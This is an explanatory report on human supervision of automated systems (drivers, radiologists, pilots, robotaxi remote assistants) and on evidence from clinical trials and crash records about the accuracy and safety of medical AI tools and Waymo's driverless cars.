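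The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) followed people driving a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which controls speed and keeps the car in its lane but requires constant supervision. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month, drivers using the system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

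A follow-up with three more groups only partly repeated this result. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reported that drivers in one group did not become more distracted over the month, but were already distracted more than 30 per cent of the time. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash had looked away from the road, and these studies suggest that such lapses are common among people who supervise automation.

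*Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of vibrating cues for distracted drivers, summarises earlier research which found that in other fields too, supervisors know less about what is going on as automation becomes more reliable. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes this with a lumberjack analogy, where more automation improves routine work but people respond worse when it fails.

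The effect can cancel out an improvement in the machine. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its driver misses one error in 100, leaving one uncorrected error per million miles. Engineers then reduce the car's errors to one every 100,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses one in five. Uncorrected errors now occur every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a developer can't measure the car and the driver separately and multiply the results.

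### Doctors and wrong advice

Doctors who use AI to read scans have more time than drivers, and they see each suggestion before acting on it. The danger for them is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

*Augmentation or erosion* reviews a 2023 experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting grades, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

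| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists lost almost half their accuracy when the suggestion was wrong rather than correct. This gap includes any help they got from the correct suggestions, so it overstates the loss compared with reading alone. Radiologists would also be unlikely to trust a product for long if it was wrong on 30 per cent of scans.

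A smaller study of brain scans found less effect on experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23 per cent of readings, down from 63 per cent without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63 per cent of readings both with and without AI. But each figure comes from only 30 readings, too few to show that experience generally protects readers.

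Results also depend on the type of participant. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the others used paid online volunteers, who had little reason to check the AI's advice on matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Automation bias in professionals is real, but its size in everyday practice is uncertain.

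Supervisors may also lose the skill they need to catch errors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres began using it to spot polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

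The study compared different patients at different times, so something other than the AI may explain part of the fall. It also lasted only about half a year, which is a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may simply have searched less carefully once they were used to having help. Okumura and colleagues reached the opposite result in another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, so the question is still open. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes their result as a reassuring signal.

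### Pilots and control rooms

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to choose another airport when something went wrong, and the researchers deliberately left the AI without some relevant information. In one scenario the destination closed, and the AI favoured Hanover because it had no information about the heavy traffic there. One group saw recommendations once the problem arose. Another saw hints about nearby airports throughout the flight but no recommendations, and a third saw both.

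| Support | Pilots who chose Hanover |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

In the group that saw only recommendations, the two pilots who thought of the traffic had both set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options first. The system's hints marked slightly wet runways in red, and some pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe.

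With eight pilots in each group, the only statistically significant difference was between pilots who received AI recommendations and those who had no AI, and its true size could be far smaller or larger. The pilots also had minutes to decide, and the experiment did not cover sudden flight-control problems like those the crews in the 737 MAX accidents had to diagnose while flying.

There is little evidence for power grids. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in the control rooms of transmission operators as "still in its infancy". In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (2025), Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested one of the first such tools at the grid operator TenneT. The tool proposes several plans for relieving overloaded lines, and an operator chooses among them. All eight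 users completed the test tasks, some with help, and reported moderate trust in AI tools of this kind. Only three rated the tool's ease of use, and they rated it highly. The test included no poor plans, so it can't show whether the users would have rejected one.

Experiments in other control rooms are only a partial substitute. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) placed 92 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant and gave a quarter of them AI support. Their average age was 25, and they had backgrounds in chemical engineering. The plant's alarms and procedures are much like a grid's, but the participants could not know the plant as well as an experienced grid operator knows the local network.

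### Remote help for robotaxis

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote assistants worked. Waymo replied that its cars send a request in ambiguous situations, such as when a lane is blocked. An agent looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path, then returns to a pool to wait for the next car. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and can reject the advice. According to Waymo, most requests resolve themselves before an agent answers.

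Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, or 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. Waymo described the average time for a complete answer only as "a matter of seconds", which is too slow to prevent a collision. Waymo doesn't rely on agents to prevent collisions.

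Tesla told the senator that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, stated that its staff cannot drive them remotely, and that if a lorry's request goes unanswered, it will make a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the motorway. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often their cars need help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, outsiders can't judge whether 70 agents are enough. The average load may matter less than the peak, because cars with the same software tend to need help in the same situations. If a power cut darkened a city's traffic lights and 600 cars requested help at once, 70 agents who took 30 seconds per request would need more than four minutes to answer them all.

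All the companies assured the senator that their cars would disregard dangerous advice, but the report cites a US National Transportation Safety Board case in which a Waymo car received incorrect information from an agent and then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. One case doesn't give an error rate, but it shows a weakness in the assurance. A car can reject a path that its sensors show to be blocked, but it is much less able to check an agent's answer about something its own software couldn't determine with confidence. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that the important question is whether the robotaxi and its assistant are acceptably safe in combination.

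### What improves supervision, and what it costs

Warnings that people can hear or feel are the simplest improvement for drivers, and they cost little. Earlier warnings also help, unless they come so early that drivers start to dismiss them. Liang and colleagues propose that the car use cabin cameras and sensors to estimate how long the driver will need to take over, then add a buffer. That may suit a distracted driver better than a fixed seven seconds, but it requires monitoring the driver continuously and adds another prediction that can be wrong. Practice shortens the next takeover by about a second, which suggests that occasional drills would help people whose automation rarely fails.

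Designers can show how confident the AI is to the people who approve its recommendations. Zhang, Feger and colleagues cite several experiments in which this helped people decide when to trust a recommendation. Explanations of the AI's reasoning have helped less and can increase blind trust. However, a confidence figure helps only if it is accurate, and a neural network given an unfamiliar input may produce a wrong answer with high confidence.

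Another method is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This reduces overreliance, but users dislike it, and a hospital would have to pay for the extra reading time. It also leaves people without help while they form their judgement. The continuous hints in the experiment with pilots were an attempt to avoid this by helping them think ahead before they needed a decision. After an engine failure, pilots with both hints and recommendations decided about two minutes faster than pilots without AI. But when the destination closed, three of the eight still chose Hanover.

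### In charge, or only to blame

The best argument for keeping a person in charge is that people can use information the machine lacks. Most pilots without AI avoided Hanover, usually because they had considered the traffic. In Ukraine, staff restored power by closing breakers by hand after attackers had taken over the control software. If a named person makes the final decision, the public can also hold that person responsible.

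Critics reply that supervisors sometimes have responsibility without real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The description fits drivers of partially automated cars well. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* notes that these drivers remain legally accountable even though the automation can weaken their sense of responsibility for what the car does. An expert quoted in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) argues that designers should either rely less on the driver or actively manage the driver's attention.

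The critics of human supervision are right about a driver who gets two seconds' warning after an hour with nothing to do. Their argument is much weaker for a TenneT operator who compares several plans for the next day's grid and can reject them all. For cases between these two, a company that counts a human supervisor as a safety measure could test its supervisors by planting errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did, and publish how many the supervisors catch.

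## Clinical trials and hospital validation studies

Dratsch and colleagues could count radiologists' mistakes, but not measure how those mistakes would have affected patients. Medical researchers can measure these effects with a randomised trial, in which they randomly assign patients to machine-assisted or usual care and follow both groups. With enough patients, random assignment balances age and illness between the groups, so a later difference in health probably comes from the machine. Makers of cars and aircraft and operators of power grids rarely run such trials.

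### From stored data to patients' health

Medical AI usually goes through cheaper tests before anyone randomises patients. *Validation is not enough* (2026) describes the first three steps below as the usual forms of validation, and hospitals and researchers can add three more:

1. Developers test the model on cases they held back from its training data.
2. They test it on data from a later period at the same hospital.
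3. Researchers test it at a different hospital, which is called external validation.
4. A hospital runs it on current patients without showing clinicians the output.
5. Researchers fix the software, enrol new patients and compare its answers with a more reliable diagnosis.
6. Researchers randomise patients or clinicians and measure what happens to the patients.

Accuracy alone can't show that patients benefit, because a correct answer changes nothing if the doctor ignores it or already knew.

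The trial of IDx-DR, the eye-screening software that the FDA authorised in 2018, shows how far accuracy can fall outside the laboratory. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The researchers locked the software before the trial, and ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers also took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded those pictures.

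Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software flagged 173 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of people with more than mild disease that it flags, was 87.2 per cent after statistical adjustment. Its specificity, the share of other people that it clears, was 90.7 per cent. Both figures exceeded the targets set in advance, which were 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity.

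An almost identical system had reached 97 per cent sensitivity on laboratory data. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons for the lower sensitivity in the trial. In the laboratory, the experts had graded the same images that the software analysed, so both could miss the same disease. In the trial, clinic staff took poorer photographs than specialists would have, and the researchers selected patients less strictly.

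The software's true sensitivity could be as low as 81.8 per cent. In addition, 40 participants had no completed expert grading, and if the software was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity was 80.7 per cent. But it missed only one of 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software. The trial did not follow patients to see whether they kept their sight. A later randomised trial measured something closer to patients' health, whether young people with diabetes completed their eye examination. Autonomous AI raised the completion rate to 100 per cent, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*.

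### Insulin and mammograms

Boris Kovatchev, who helped build the simulator that replaced animal tests of insulin controllers, also worked on a randomised trial in people. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) compared 112 patients using a system that adjusts insulin automatically with 56 using a pump and a glucose sensor without that automation.

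With automation, the share of time that glucose stayed between 3.9 and 10 millimoles per litre rose from 61 to 71 per cent, while in the control group it stayed at 59 per cent. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day, and patients also spent about 13 fewer minutes a day with low glucose. The control group matters because people may manage their diabetes more carefully once they join a study. *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes* warns that researchers can't assess efficacy without one.

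Nobody in either group had a serious episode of low glucose. But 112 people over six months add up to only 56 patient-years, so by the calculation behind the 3/*p* rule, the trial rules out only rates above about one episode in 19 patient-years. Engineers also designed this controller by hand, so although the trial is a good template for testing a neural network that doses insulin, it isn't evidence that such a network would be safe.

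The Swedish MASAI trial did test a learned component, and on a much larger scale. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results showed 44 per cent less reading work and 29 per cent more cancers detected.

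Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient. The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are not detected at screening but are diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results for 105,934 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

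The 12 per cent drop could be due to chance, since the data fit anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20 per cent worse, and it narrowly succeeded.

AI raised sensitivity from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent with no loss of specificity. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and that there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 338/(338 + 93), or 78 per cent, so most of the increase comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. The trial can't yet show how many of the women with those extra cancers benefited. A similar interval-cancer rate with far less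 reading is still a good reason for a health service short of radiologists to use the system.

### A sepsis alarm that was usually wrong

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

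Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7 per cent. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 per cent. The other 6,128 alerts were false alarms among 35,903 stays without sepsis, which makes the specificity 83 per cent. For 1,000 typical patients, that means:

- 70 have sepsis, and the model raises an alert for 33 per cent of them, or 23;
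- 930 do not have sepsis, and the model raises an alert for 17 per cent of them, or 158;
- 23 of the 181 alerts are correct, or about one in eight.

Much of the problem is that patients without sepsis outnumbered those with it by 930 to 70. Even if the model had caught all 70 cases, only 70 of 228 alerts, or 31 per cent, would have been correct. Alerts that could have changed a patient's treatment were rarer still. Across the whole study, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, one for every 38 alerts.

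Researchers often measure such a model's performance by the chance that it scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. A model that guesses scores 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to what Epic had trained the model to predict. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted. The model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise and when, but hospitals needed warning of the cases doctors were missing.

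This was a failure of validity, and it would have occurred even if the model had met Epic's definition perfectly. HealthITAnalytics reported that in a later study, the model's accuracy was only about 53 per cent when researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model may have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the Michigan findings, arguing that the researchers had set the alert threshold too low. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model, which already missed two-thirds of cases, would have missed more.

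Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They set each alert threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
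|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a sepsis patient higher | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold needed (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at all four sites. At the same sensitivity, only 7 to 14 per cent of the old version's alerts were correct. But a hospital can't copy another's settings, because Emory's threshold of 37 would miss many more cases in Michigan. The last row counts patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival. The model's scores are unreliable at that stage, before a blood count is available. If these patients are included, the model gave advance warning of only about 42 per cent of Michigan's cases.

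The definition of sepsis in that study also required doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can therefore appear correct because it prompted a doctor to order them, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change with the new version. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 visits and counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases of sepsis. The model's apparent accuracy varied with the definition, so a hospital has to decide which cases it wants to catch before it can judge how well the model works.

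Neither 2026 study measured whether the alerts saved lives. Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, and that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

### When the patients change

A model can become less accurate after a hospital has tested it. Researchers call this performance drift. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) names two main causes, changes in the patients and in how common the predicted outcome is. If the rate of sepsis fell from 7 to 3.5 per cent and Epic's first model kept the same sensitivity and specificity, the share of its alerts that were correct would drop from one in eight to one in 15.

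*Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) recounts that alerts from a sepsis model rose by 43 per cent early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and its users temporarily switched it off. The study also tracked prediction models over 11 years and 1.7 million surgical cases among American veterans. Gaps in accuracy between groups of patients changed over time, and updating a model sometimes widened them. A hospital that retrains a model to restore its average accuracy therefore has to check its accuracy for each group again.

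Dutta and colleagues found no drift in the second version of Epic's model, but they monitored it for less than six months. The model ranked Black patients slightly more accurately than white patients (0.92 against 0.88). Its accuracy differed much more by type of visit, with a score of 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of all visits ended with the emergency department sending the patient home. Few of these patients had sepsis, so including them makes the model look more accurate than it is for the patients ward doctors treat.

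### Language models in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check notes during a consultation. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a serious one that the clinician must acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Most of the researchers were from Penda and OpenAI. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

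Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomised 103 clinicians rather than patients, because clinicians could apply what they learned from the tool to patients they treated without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a missed diagnosis or a return visit for unresolved symptoms.

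Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the group with AI and 2.0 per cent in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the data were consistent with anything from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, had 585 patients without AI and 90 with it.

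The tool did improve the notes, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. Medical reviewers rated only 4 per cent of 1,000 red-alert responses as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But testing the model's answers alone would not have shown that clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of these cases, or that the reviewers considered the clinicians' response to it unjustified in 72 per cent.

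Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. They estimate that detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

Tools that only write notes can also affect care, because other clinicians rely on those notes. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, describes a comparison of two such tools with usual note-taking. Both tools improved some measures of doctors' burnout but made clinically significant errors.

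### Slow trials and fast software

The MASAI trial enrolled its first patients in April 2021, and its main result was published in January 2026. The Kenyan trial enrolled its patients in only three months, but its results appeared almost a year later, after OpenAI had released several newer models. Agweyu and colleagues describe the trial's findings as a benchmark for a single point in time.

Makers can repeat the cheaper accuracy studies after an update. When the company behind IDx-DR paired an improved version with a handheld camera, it ran a new prospective study at eight sites, *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, in 2023. Repeating a trial the size of MASAI for every update would be impractical.

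Staged rollout can fill part of this gap. A hospital introducing a new tool to every ward can randomize the order and compare wards that have the tool with those still waiting. It can also run each update silently alongside the current version before switching, then monitor accuracy in each patient group. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* (2026) recommends that hospitals name someone responsible for this and decide beforehand what would make them stop using the tool.

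Few hospitals seem ready to do so. The same article observes that many institutions use AI without a lasting system for monitoring it. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) finds many proposed ways to detect drift but few reports of monitoring in practice. An interview study, *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), suggests that the obstacle is partly organisational, since nobody is clearly responsible for monitoring.

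Monitoring can show that a sepsis model's alerts have become less accurate, but without a comparison group it can't show that patients are better off with the alerts than without them. For a tool that strongly affects treatment, one good randomised trial followed by monitoring is more convincing than either alone. Regulators also have to decide which later updates to the tool to allow without a new trial.

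### Randomising cars and power grids

A ride-hailing company could run something close to a clinical trial. It could randomly assign a robotaxi or a human driver to each customer willing to take either, so that both would cover similar streets at similar times. Kalra and Paddock calculated that detecting a 20 per cent lower rate of reported crashes would take 65 million miles, but they assumed that the human rate was already known. A trial that has to measure both rates needs roughly twice as many miles in each group, or 260 million in total. A robotaxi fleet that drives two million miles a week would cover its half in 65 weeks. By the same reasoning, a trial comparing death rates would need 44 billion miles, which is too many to be practical.

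Comparing two versions of the software is easier, because a company can send an update to a random half of its cars. Within days, it could compare the two halves on frequent events such as hard braking, though these are only a substitute for crashes. Pedestrians can't consent to either experiment, but the same is true of ordinary software updates.

A grid operator has only one grid, so it would have to randomise periods of time. It could draw lots each morning to decide whether the control room uses a new forecasting tool that day. Electricity companies have similarly tested lower supply voltages by using them on alternate days. Randomising by day suits outcomes that appear every day, such as forecast errors and the cost of reserve generation. It works poorly if one day's decisions affect the next, and blackouts are too rare to measure this way.

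## Crash, recall and reliability records

Nobody has randomly assigned passengers to robotaxis or human drivers, so researchers compare the crash records of robotaxis with those of people driving nearby. These records cover real weather, roadworks and other drivers, including combinations that no simulator's makers thought of. But robotaxis and people drive in different places and under different crash-reporting rules, and researchers must correct for both differences before they can conclude much from the comparison.

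### What counts as a crash

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on during the 30 seconds before the crash. Until June 2025 the order covered almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it causes injury or damage above a threshold, typically $1,000, and many don't report even those crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported.

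This difference is large enough to reverse the result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind that article, found 372 reported crashes of Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel, over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. That is 7.4 per million miles, 83 per cent more than the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same cities. The researchers read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the car. Only 64 of the 372 crashes met that standard, even with the doubtful ones included. Counting only those, Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent below the human rate.

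Crash rates also depend on whether a study counts crashes or crashed vehicles. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own car every time it is in a crash, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, a review by Waymo researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), lists several studies that used the crash figure instead, which understates the human rate by more than 40 per cent.

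### Which crashes Waymo avoids

The study by IIHS, which insurers fund, is the best independent check on Waymo so far, although its mileage data come from Waymo. The study excludes motorways, where the driverless cars did not yet operate.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Difference from human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | −68% | −75% to −60% |
| Side impact or angled | 23 | −61% | −74% to −41% |
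| Sideswipe | 9 | −77% | −88% to −55% |
| Waymo hit another car from behind | 2 | −91% | −98% to −63% |
| Another car hit Waymo from behind | 13 | −40% | −65% to +3% |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | −85% | −94% to −60% |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | +19% | −62% to +269% |

Three crashes with cyclists are too few to support a conclusion. Waymo's own figures cover far more driving, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in five urban areas by June 2026. The company focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, because people are more likely to report these to the police. It takes human crash rates from police records in the same counties, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported.

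| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Only one vehicle involved | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Across all crash types, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, which works out at about 183 where human drivers would have had 1,024. A standard calculation for counts of rare events gives a 95 per cent interval of 79 to 85 per cent fewer. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

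The figures imply three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where human drivers would have had 58. That is a reduction of 95 per cent, with an interval of roughly 85 to 99. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), also by Waymo's researchers, had found a reduction of 85 per cent over 56.7 million miles, with a wider interval of 39 to 99. The extra miles have mainly raised the lower end of the interval, which now rules out a modest benefit.

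Figures for a single city can still mislead when few crashes are expected. Waymo's page lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about ten such crashes in Los Angeles, so having none is impressive. They would have had only about two in Atlanta, where a fleet no better than human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of having none.

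### Two human benchmarks for San Francisco

Waymo and IIHS both find that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but their estimates of the human crash rate differ. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found 1.27. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes raises its figure by a factor of about 1.5, but without it the figure would still be more than three times that of IIHS. Much of the remaining gap is probably geographic, because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the busy districts where its passengers travel.

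Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 47 per cent lower than the IIHS human benchmark, rather than 90 per cent lower. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because its count includes slight injuries that a human driver might never report. Teoh and colleagues applied one standard to both sides and found that Waymo had 76 per cent fewer injury crashes in the city. Waymo's rate is lower in every comparison, but the size of the difference, including the 90 per cent figure, depends heavily on the choice of benchmark.

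### Whether the cars prevent deaths

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives a national average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

The IIHS data give a better estimate than the national average, which includes motorways and empty country roads. In the cities IIHS studied, 4,895 drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This figure includes both drivers when two cars collide, which matches how a fleet counts its own cars. At that rate, six drivers would be involved in fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage.

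News reports describe two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in those areas up to June 2026. One was a pile-up in San Francisco in January 2025, which NBC Bay Area called the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The other was in Tempe, Arizona, that September. According to Boing Boing (2025), a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another car then hit the motorcyclist and drove off.

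A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers, with six fatal crashes expected, would have a 6 per cent chance of having two or fewer. The data are consistent with anything from 96 per cent fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 20 per cent more. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to make a claim about deaths, and does not report them separately. If fatal crashes continued at the same rate, the difference would become statistically significant at around 400 million miles. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in June, the fleet would reach that total early in 2027.

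That estimate depends on the human rate, which varies by place and time. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found that the rate of fatal crashes per mile was 7.5 times as high in Memphis as in Boston, and 6.2 times as high on weekend nights as on weekdays in daylight. A third death, in Dallas in August 2026, falls outside the period. In *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, Alvarez (2026) reported that another vehicle had thrown the pedestrian into the Waymo's path.

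Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues warn against inferring the death rate from milder crashes, because head-on, pedestrian and single-vehicle crashes make up a larger share of fatal crashes than of minor ones. Waymo does very well on pedestrian and single-vehicle crashes. It had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, where human drivers would have had 13, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

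### Objections and replies

Some critics think the average driver is too easy a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues cite an estimate that sober, rested and attentive drivers crash at two-thirds of the overall rate. Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 73 per cent below that lower rate. A similar objection is that the average includes old cars without modern safety equipment. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90 per cent fewer than recent models. Teoh and colleagues add that beating human drivers does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

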